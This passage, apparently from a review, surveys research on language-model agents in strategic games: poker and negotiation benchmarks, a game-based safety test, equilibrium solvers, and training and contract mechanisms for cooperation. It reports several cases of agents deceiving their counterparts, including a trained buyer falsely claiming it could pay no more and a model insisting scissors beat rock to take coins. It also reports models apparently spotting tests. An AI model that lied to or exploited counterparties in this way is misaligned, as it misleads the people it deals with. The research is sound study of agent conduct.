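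Much of the randomness in an agent's play probably comes from the cards. Even if an agent always bets with a king and always folds with a ten, its opponents cannot see its hand, so they cannot be sure what it will do. The calculation also assumes that a model's other moves are at equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited several habits together might gain more. Opponents in the tournament could not learn these habits because each match was a single anonymous deal, but a company that haggles with the same model thousands of times can.

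### Telling the agent whom it faces

To measure how much it helps to know an opponent's strategy, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies as programs for 20 of the games. Other models played against these programs, sometimes with the opponent's strategy printed in the rulebook. On the same deals, models won 0.72 more chips per game when the rulebook included the strategy, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

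Five of these games could be solved exactly. Here 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 is the best.

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models found nearly the best response once they knew the strategy, much like the models that Zhang and Sarkar told about an opponent's level. Llama apparently couldn't use the information on these five games, but across all the games it wasn't clear that strong models benefited more than weak ones.

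In the models' written reasoning, planning ahead was associated with higher winnings in games that called for it, but thinking about the opponent was not. A single deal gives a player little information, so this isn't a fair test of whether reasoning about others helps in a long negotiation. Giving models more time to think raised winnings in all four model families tested, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically clear.

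### Scoring every decision

*Instrumenting Failure*, from November 2026, takes the decision-by-decision approach further. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. At each decision, the model chose a move and then, in a separate call that didn't include the move, reported its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding.

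The method checks eight properties. Relabelling the options or rescaling the payoffs should not change which move a good player chooses. The player should adapt over many hands, randomise where that helps, state well-calibrated beliefs, and act sensibly even in positions that an equilibrium player would never reach. Its beliefs should fit the evidence, and its moves should fit its beliefs. It should buy information only when it is worth the price.

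The three models' moves were best responses to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time. A random move would have been a best response 36 to 38 percent of the time, because several moves are often equally good. OLMo's moves matched its stated beliefs no more often than chance wherever they responded to the situation.

An equilibrium player would vary its move with the situation in 38 of the combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of those 38, the model never varied its move with the situation. Asking whether such a player's moves follow its beliefs makes little sense. The method therefore withholds a belief score, with a stated reason, when the data can't support one. It withheld 57 of 180 scores.

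Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.2 cut the number of combinations with a constant move from 16 to 5, even though the set tested at 0.2 was slightly larger, at 46. Part of the models' apparent blind spot came from using temperature 0, which always selects the most likely word.

Scoring everything against an equilibrium can penalize a model for reasoning correctly. An equilibrium player's bets reveal something about its card, but one of the four opponents always bets, so its bets reveal nothing. A model that had correctly worked out this opponent's strategy would therefore lose marks for ignoring the bet. Measuring regret against the actual opponent would fix this, but only where the tester knows that opponent's strategy.

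### Winning because others fail

The MindGames arena rated its entrants with TrueSkill. Each agent starts with an estimated skill of 25 and high uncertainty, and every result moves the estimate by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. TrueSkill can handle games with two to six players, which a simple win rate can't do well.

A trained 8-billion-parameter model from the team In2AI won the general track's unrestricted division, ahead of agents that prompted the much larger GPT-5. This ranking is reasonably informative because two of the track's three games had few or no errors.

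The Secret Mafia ranking is a less reliable measure of skill because opponents made so many errors. The top-ranked agent among the small models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error counted as a forfeit. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game. *MINDGAMES* suggests as a rule of thumb that if more than about 30 percent of games contain errors and the typical broken-off game ends before its halfway point, the ranking reflects how well agents survive others' failures rather than how well they play.

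In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the rating can't reward a group for cooperating. The highest total earns +1 and every lower total earns −1, so three agents that always cooperate tie and get +1 each, as do three agents that always defect. Invalid answers also defaulted to "cooperate", so an agent that wrote gibberish would have appeared cooperative.

The organisers have since released a fixed set of opponents with frozen ratings. A new agent can play against them without changing anybody else's score, and its own rating doesn't depend on who else enters, but all new agents face opponents from 2025.

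### Fifteen thousand negotiations

In the Yale-led study *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which gave 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Agents could chat freely, but they made and accepted offers through separate commands, so the study didn't need a language model to judge whether they had reached a deal.

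The study measures **surplus share**, the portion of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits that an agent captures. In the bike sale, the seller would take as little as $30 and the buyer would pay up to $70, so a price of $60 gives the seller $30 of the $40 at stake, or 75 percent. The study also measures the **deal rate**, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement, and the **violation rate**, which is how often an agent accepts a deal worse than its own limit. In a third of the listings, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. Sellers accepted a loss in 0 to 2.3 percent of those cases.

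The most successful model won the largest share of the value in its deals and had the highest deal rate, although tough bargainers might be expected to close fewer deals. As a seller, it opened far above its limit and then came down in measured steps, which let it find out what each buyer would pay. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

Every agent's prompt recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so the ranking partly measures how well models follow negotiating advice. With only five models, it is also hard to separate the effect of the strategy from everything else about the model that used it. All five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

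An agent's results also depend on its opponents. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that opening offers largely determined what language models agreed on. The models could accurately infer what the other side valued, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. A high opening price may do well in Yale's tournament because the other agents are easily anchored, and it would fail against a buyer who simply walks away. *PieArena* (2026) does include a human comparison, with 167 negotiation sessions from a business school, and reports that frontier agents have reached the level of MBA students.

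Some of these measures are also becoming less useful for comparing models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained with one another 1,440 times and reached agreement every time, so the deal rate can't rank them. Only three of the agreements were irrational, all with Qwen as the seller.

It also isn't obvious whether a rating measures the model or its instructions. Yale gave all five models the same prompt template. In a competition that MIT Sloan describes, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that held over 180,000 negotiations, so the contest compared prompts. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, varied both and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

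### A safety test made of games

Cobben and colleagues' GT-HarmBench uses games to look for harmful choices rather than to measure skill. Its scenarios are based on entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. In one, two defence ministers each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Others are versions of Chicken or Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by taking a risk together, but each has a safe option alone.

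Fifteen models each played against themselves and reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time. These are five of them.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |

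Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's capability and its score. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, did better than GPT-5.2. Llama might give more weight to the common good, but it might also be responding to a story that makes one option sound nicer, or have failed to recognise that defecting gives a higher payoff. The score would be the same in all three cases, and only the first would be very reassuring if the model were negotiating for a defence ministry.

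Other features of the test affect the scores. In the coordination stories, shuffling the order of the options lowered models' scores by an average of 10.5 percentage points, because many had been picking the first option. When different models played each other, they reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often than when each played itself, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. A judge that read the models' reasoning found signs that they had recognised a test and adjusted to it in only 0.34 percent of samples, though it could not detect suspicions the models did not write down.

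### From skill to conduct

Skill at closed games carries over to some other games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the same software to build three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models finished in nearly the same order on these six games as on the betting games, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.90 after controlling for the models' positions on a general chatbot leaderboard, although with only ten models the interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.

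All six games still had rules and clear legal moves. The agents sharing a server in Anthropic's migration experiment had neither, and their important decisions were which moves to consider and whether to use them. In Project Swap, too, the agents traded well once trading began, but the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which more skill at poker wouldn't fix. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its principal's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

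A strong result in closed games is good evidence that an agent can pick profitable moves from a list, but weak evidence of what it will choose when it has options beyond the list. Measuring that propensity requires a different kind of test.

A test of an agent's conduct needs a standard other than the game's payoff. GENSTRAT prompts models to win chips, so a bluff is good play and doesn't show whether the model would deceive a customer. The tester also has to check that the agent understood its options. Huynh and colleagues did this by separately asking the models which plan earned more. Without those questions, the models' conduct in the climate game could have been mistaken for bad arithmetic.

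The tester should also vary the temptation. An agent that keeps a promise when breaking it would gain $1 may break it for $1,000, and the tester can't detect this with a single payoff table. A test of skill uses prompts meant to get the best possible performance, but a test of propensity should use the prompts, tools and working conditions that the agent will have in its job, including the badly written prompts.

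Finally, average scores are better for measuring an agent's skill than its conduct. A single act of sabotage in a thousand jobs may be the only result that matters, even though a poker rating hardly changes after one foolish bet in a thousand. If an agent behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 1 percent, since an agent with that rate has a roughly 5 percent chance of behaving well in all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 negotiations a day would misbehave in about 100 of them.

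## Steering agents with solvers and training

Someone whose agent negotiates badly can improve it without changing the game. They can compute a good move with an equilibrium solver and pass it to the model as an instruction, or they can train the model further. Both methods make the agent better at earning the payoffs defined in the game, but that improvement may not benefit the people it deals with.

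### Two solvers

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a standard solver for games with hidden information. It goes through the game tree many times and updates every player's strategy after each pass. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites CFR to improve it. The paper divides the algorithm into three parts, which add up regrets, turn the totals into a new strategy, and average the strategies from all the passes.

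Take the earlier bike sale in which half the buyers value the bike at $70 and half at $50, and a buyer may write that money is tight. Suppose that on some pass, 30 percent of $70 buyers and 90 percent of $50 buyers write this, and the seller's agent asks for $60 or $40 half the time each. CFR multiplies each payoff by the probability that chance and the other player's moves lead to that point. It ignores how likely the player's own earlier moves made it, hence the word "counterfactual". After the message, the seller's options are worth:

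- **$60:** 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, because only $70 buyers accept
- **$40:** (0.15 + 0.45) × 10 = 6
- **the current strategy:** 5.25, the average of the two

The regret is therefore +0.75 for $40 and −0.75 for $60. By the same arithmetic, the regret for $60 is +3.25 when the buyer doesn't write the message. CFR adds these regrets to running totals, then uses the regret-matching rule described earlier to play moves in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals started at zero, the seller's agent will now ask for $40 after the message and $60 without it.

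That changes the buyer's regrets. A $70 buyer now gains 30 by writing the message and only 10 by leaving it out, so more $70 buyers write it on later passes. Once every buyer does, the message carries no information and $60 is the better price again. Strategies can cycle like this for a long time, so CFR averages them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, so CFR guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker solution concept that deviation ratings use.

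CFR needs a fixed list of moves. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build the list as they go:

1. Start with a few complete strategies for each player.
2. Play them against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Compute an equilibrium of that table.
4. Find a strategy that does well against the equilibrium, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, the process first adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the process adds scissors next. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats that, so the process stops.

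### Advice during a conversation

Gemp and colleagues run CFR on their game trees of emails and debates, where the moves are instructions to the model. On each turn, they look up the solver's probabilities for the current information set, draw an instruction such as "calm" and add it to the prompt. The unguided model always gets the instruction "any". They compare the guided and unguided models in 200 generated games of each type.

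| Game | Gain from switching to the solver's advice | NashConv when both players follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column gives the gain from switching to the solver, starting from two unguided players. A debate win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, so 0.106 is roughly one more win in ten debates. The second column shows that when both players follow the solver's advice, neither can gain much by switching to another instruction on the list. But the solver had already searched these trees, so it had the emails each instruction would produce, whereas an opponent in a real negotiation would write new ones.

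For conversations the solver has not solved, Gemp and colleagues use the small network described earlier, which learned to imitate the solver's answers from 200 games. A separate language model, T5, turns the conversation into 768 numbers, from which the network predicts the solver's probabilities. Players mostly chose the model with this guidance for trading fruit but not for scheduling, where the network did not reproduce the solver's advantage.

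Gemp and colleagues use PSRO to add new tones to the list, testing each candidate against the current equilibrium. In the fruit game, the equilibrium at first favored "submissive". They guess this was because the tone made the other model feel some duty to be fair. PSRO then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", in that order.

PaLM 2 L often failed to write the fruit-trading emails in the tone it was given. A classifier identified the intended tone 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and only 17 percent of the time when the tone was "submissive". The solver's advice could still help, because the payoffs it uses come from the emails each instruction produced. But the solver's preference for "submissive" is poor evidence that submissive traders do well.

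The best-known earlier case of a planner guiding a language model is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then submit orders for their armies simultaneously. Cicero's planner chose orders for itself and for the player it was writing to, and its language model wrote messages to fit the plan. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero as the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. Diplomacy is easier for a planner than the fruit game because its rules list the legal orders and the board shows who is winning. In the fruit game, each move is a tone, and a language model has to judge the result.

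### Loops of simulated replies

A language model can also suggest strategies that a solver would otherwise have to search for. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 2 70B. When they simply asked the model to divide its troops in Colonel Blotto, it chose almost at random among the 45 possible divisions. Its two most frequent choices each left two battlefields empty, so they could never win.

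Their remedy is a loop in which the program draws moves from earlier rounds, tells the model that the opponent will probably play them, and asks for replies. In two versions of the loop, the program then simulates games to see which replies earn the most, and these become the next round's strategy. One of these versions seeks replies to the previous round's strategy only, and the other to an equal mixture of the strategies from all earlier rounds. A third version, based on PSRO, seeks replies to the equilibrium of the moves found so far and adds the model's most common reply to the list.

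The table gives the reported exploitability, which is zero if no opponent can profit from knowing the strategy. In the tennis game, two coaches each choose the order in which their four players compete. In the auction, losers also pay their bids.

| Game | Answers the previous round | Answers all earlier rounds | Answers the equilibrium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
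| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

The first version cycles through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always plays the move that beats the opponent's last one. In Colonel Blotto, its strategies repeated every three rounds, and an opponent who knew the current one would win every time.

In each of these games, one of the other two versions reached the lowest exploitability, but it improved on the unaided model by less than one might expect. Random play is hard to exploit, so the unaided model already scored well on this measure while choosing bad moves. Winnings are a useful second check. In Colonel Blotto, all three versions earned at least as much as the unaided model. In the auction, the version with the lowest exploitability only tied with the unaided model and earned less than the same model prompted to reason step by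 step.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* runs PSRO with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each new strategy as a program. The paper tested the programs in repeated Leduc poker, a six-card game, against three opponents: an equilibrium player, one that always calls, and one that folds whenever it can. The best programs averaged 49.3 against these three, compared with 39.8 for the equilibrium strategy, and lost only 4.4 to the equilibrium player. They did better because they detected an opponent's habits and adjusted, which a fixed equilibrium strategy doesn't do.

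The model needed information about opponents to write strategies that avoided heavy losses. In 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 older programs, strategies written from descriptions of the earlier opponents lost their worst match by 67, while those written without such information lost theirs by 614.

### Training on the other player's reasoning

Strat-Reasoner, by He and colleagues, trains the model itself to reason about its opponent, whereas solver advice and simulated replies leave the model unchanged. On every turn, the trained model writes out the opponent's aim last turn, the move the opponent expects from it now, its own intended move, and a prediction of the opponent's next move.

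During training, the opponent's private reasoning is available too, so a judge can check three of these four statements. If the seller's agent writes that the buyer expects the seller to drop to $50, and the buyer's agent had privately predicted exactly that, the statement scores close to 1. The turn's score is the average of the three scores.

The model writes several alternative responses for the same turn, and each gets credit equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 get credits of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The method multiplies this credit by a weight and adds it to the usual credit, which comes from rewards later in the game. The agent therefore gets some credit for reading the opponent correctly, even in a game it goes on to lose.

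This design is flawed because only one of the alternative responses continues the game, yet the judge compares all of them with what the opponent did in that continuation. A response that makes a different move is therefore scored on how well it predicts the reply to a move it didn't make.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and MiniHanabi, a small cooperative card game. They tested each version on its own game and on a harder related game, such as Leduc poker for the version trained on Kuhn poker. Where a table cell has two scores, the first is the model's score when it moved first.

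| Model | Kuhn poker | MiniHanabi | Leduc poker (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.7 / 70.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 / 56.2 |
| SPIRAL | 58.0 / 69.4 | 62.7 | 56.2 / 55.9 |
| MARSHAL | 75.1 / 73.9 | 77.1 | 66.4 / 69.2 |
| Strat-Reasoner | 94.0 / 90.5 | 80.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.7 / 86.6 | 86.0 | 80.6 / 95.1 |

He and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.1 percent, which matches the mean gain over the untrained model across all 14 scores. Strat-Reasoner beat SPIRAL and MARSHAL, the main methods it was compared with, on most scores. Both train a model by having it play against itself. MARSHAL did better when moving second in Leduc poker and against the stronger of two tic-tac-toe programs. In MiniHanabi, training with the four statements but without the credit for reasoning brought no improvement, so most of the gain there seems to come from that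 credit.

### Why ordinary training ends in defection

All of these methods try to raise an agent's own payoff, which in a social dilemma can leave everyone worse off. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it led to a higher payoff than usual, and treats the other player's behavior as fixed. Row's payoff in the one-round prisoner's dilemma was 1 + 2q − p, where p is Row's probability of cooperating and q is Column's. Lowering p always raises Row's payoff, and the same is true for Column and q, so training moves both players from mutual cooperation, where each gets 2, to mutual defection, where each gets 1.

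Repetition helps only if the other player reacts strongly enough. Suppose the probability that Column cooperates in the next round is higher by k if Row cooperates now than if Row defects. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2k, which is worth 1.8k at a discount factor of 0.9. Row therefore gains from cooperating only if k is above 0.56. An untrained partner may well react less than that, and a partner drifting toward constant defection reacts less and less.

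Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three repeated dilemmas, and ordinary training led to greedy play in all of them. In Trust-and-Split, the agents kept telling each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Opponent-shaping methods take the other player's learning into account. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early one from 2018, LOLA, in which each agent explicitly models how its own moves will change the opponent's next update. LOLA agents learned tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it far too much for a language model.

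Piche and colleagues therefore adapt a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a player does after a move than it would on average from the same position. In ordinary training, agent 1's credit for its move in round t is its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment changes this to

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …),

where A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the new term. The bracket is positive if agent 1 has been doing well lately, and then moves that help the other agent earn extra credit. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the bracket is negative and moves that hurt the other agent earn the extra credit.

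Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was +2, the credit for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.12. If that earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −2.12. The agent thus learns to reciprocate good treatment and punish bad treatment.

The new term isn't a reward for kindness. It follows from assuming that the other agent favors moves that pay it more, so that agent 1 can influence what the other does. The difference shows when one compares it with the obvious alternative of training each agent to maximise the sum of both payoffs. These are average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split:

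| First agent | Second agent | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

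Agents trained to maximize the sum of all agents' payoffs do best when they play with each other, but they cannot protect themselves against a greedy agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment get a somewhat lower joint payoff and lose only a little to greedy agents, though they also somewhat exploit partners who always cooperate.

An opponent that keeps learning is a harder test. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to earn as much as it could against a fixed gpt-oss-120b running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began exploiting the larger one, partly by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. The same training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent led to cooperation, because cooperating earned the most.

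The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs still became greedy, which lowered the average to 41.6; the other six averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a competing firm is unlikely to provide.

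In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google got agents to cooperate without any special term. They trained small sequence models, which are much simpler than language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which it faced. The agents defected instead if the researchers identified the opponent at the start or left out the fixed strategies.

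Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. An agent that faces many kinds of opponent learns to work out which kind it is playing and adapt within a game. Adapting leaves it open to extortion, because an opponent can make cooperation the agent's best reply and then cooperate less in return. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward cooperating. The researchers checked the steps separately. They froze an adaptive agent and trained a second one to extort it, then paired two extorters.

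Piche and colleagues also varied the opponents by including earlier versions of the same agent, but every run without their extra term still ended in defection. Past copies of a model that is becoming greedy probably vary much less than randomly drawn strategies. Whether the Google recipe works for language models is an open question.

### When a stronger agent lowers the total

The quality of a solver's advice is limited by the payoffs it is given. In the prisoner's dilemma, following a perfect solver's advice leads both players to defect. NashConv is then zero, but their joint payoff falls from 4 to 2. Something similar may have happened with the fruit traders. After PSRO had extended the list of tones, the equilibrium consisted mostly of "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". Gemp and colleagues also computed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players'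 gains over having no deal, and found that it was "calm". They suggest that two calm traders might get a higher joint payoff.

The same tension appeared when Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from a seller that ran on the same base model. The reward was the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' price limits, with zero for no deal and a penalty of −1 for offering more than the buyer's budget. The buyer first learned to open very low, which led to deadlock, then made more concessions, and later went back to low openings with more persuasive messages. For one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and paid $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

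Against the kind of seller it had trained with, the buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Both closed about 92 percent of deals, so the extra money came from the seller and no value disappeared. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the result was different:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.182 | 91.4% |
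| Qwen, untrained | −0.274 | 60.5% |

When a deal is possible, closing it divides the whole gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and failing to close it leaves both with nothing. With products weighted equally, the trained buyer and its seller got 75 percent of the available value, while a GPT-5.4 buyer and the same seller got 91 percent. A principal who looks only at the reward would choose the trained buyer. But training increased both the reward and the total value compared with the untrained model, so a gain for the buyer doesn't always shrink the total.

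The reward also doesn't account for honesty. In the $56 example, the trained buyer offered $30 and wrote "I can go no higher", although it could have paid $26 more. Many people haggle this way, but a company might not want its purchasing agent to learn to do so. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) likewise finds that training on games with hidden roles made agents better at reading other players, while how their social behavior changed depended on the reward.

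Giving agents more information about their peers can help or hurt the group, depending on the game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), it improved group results in games of discovery and coordination, up to a point. In games where agents could free-ride on others' contributions or crowd the same resource, it tended to lower the group's total payoff because selfish behavior spread faster.

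Principals who choose their agents' instructions face the same problem. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who could switch between selfish and collective prompts. In groups of 64, selfish prompts took over in every game and the groups did badly. In groups of four, collective prompts remained common in two of the three games, probably because some small groups had no selfish agents and did well. In a large group, a user who switches back to the collective prompt takes on the whole burden of cooperating but gets only a small part of the benefit.

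## Steering agents by changing the rules

A social dilemma comes from the game's payoffs, so better advice or more training can't remove it. A cooperation mechanism is something added to the game that gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate without making them less selfish.

### A contract and a mediator

In the prisoner's dilemma between Row and Column, a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount t.

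| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Row defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when t is more than 1, so it becomes the dominant move. Both players then cooperate, so neither has to pay.

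Signing makes sense too, if the contract binds only when both players sign. If Column signs, Row gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If Column refuses, Row's signature has no effect, so there is still an equilibrium in which both refuse and then defect.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. These are Row's payoffs:

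| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Row delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and it earns 1 more when Column delegates. Both players delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and each gets 2. This equilibrium depends on the mediator defecting for a lone delegator. If the mediator cooperated instead, Row could defect against a delegating Column and get 3.

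### Four dilemmas and six models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's past games.

They prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, a suitable contract or mediator lets the players get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and reputation if another round is likely enough. In the proof, everyone plays the better outcome and falls back on the old equilibrium if anybody deviates. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't imply that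 players will cooperate.

The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma above, the traveler's dilemma with claims from $2 to $5, and two other games. In the public goods game, three players each keep a token or contribute it, and each contributed token pays 0.5 to each player. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a partner whose business quadruples the money, while the partner decides whether to share the proceeds.

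The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were prompted to maximise their own points. For contracts and mediation, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied to the game.

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including the two that ran without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

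The table below scales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the figure also equals the share of cooperative moves, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total payoff. In repeated play, earlier rounds count for more. The last column is explained further down.

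| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
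| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game. With three players, one defector can spoil repeated cooperation for the other two, whereas a contract penalizes each player separately for defecting.

The models were fairly good at designing mechanisms. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. A sample mediator printed with the study's prompts has the flaw described above, because it cooperates even when only one player delegates. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it.

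Agents did not always use the winning design. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. In some answers, GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant move but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". But almost all agents accepted the winning contracts, after which the best move was obvious.

### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met a new partner every round. Under the reputation rule, all the models except the two versions of Gemini failed to cooperate fully in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any agent had a record. Later, these models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

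A reputation is harder to interpret than a shared past. Suppose Row defects against a known cheat. Anyone who sees only Row's moves will conclude that Row is a cheat too. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses the term "image scoring" for judging an agent by its own actions alone, and "second-order norms" for also taking its partner's reputation into account. Tewolde and colleagues' proof requires the second kind of judgment, so the record must include the partners' earlier partners.

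But the models did worse with that longer record. Shortening it from three rounds to two raised the score in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.36 to 0.54. Lowering the chance of another round from 80 to 70 percent raised the score to 0.47, although a shorter expected game should make cooperation less attractive. The models evidently weren't following the strategy in the proof.

Other ways of sharing reputations may work better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which gossip sustained cooperation among self-interested language-model agents that read one another's messages before acting. But *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current models judge reputations too leniently. Under every stable rule that sustains cooperation in the group games it analyses, an agent helps only if all the others have good reputations.

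### Selection and stated reasons

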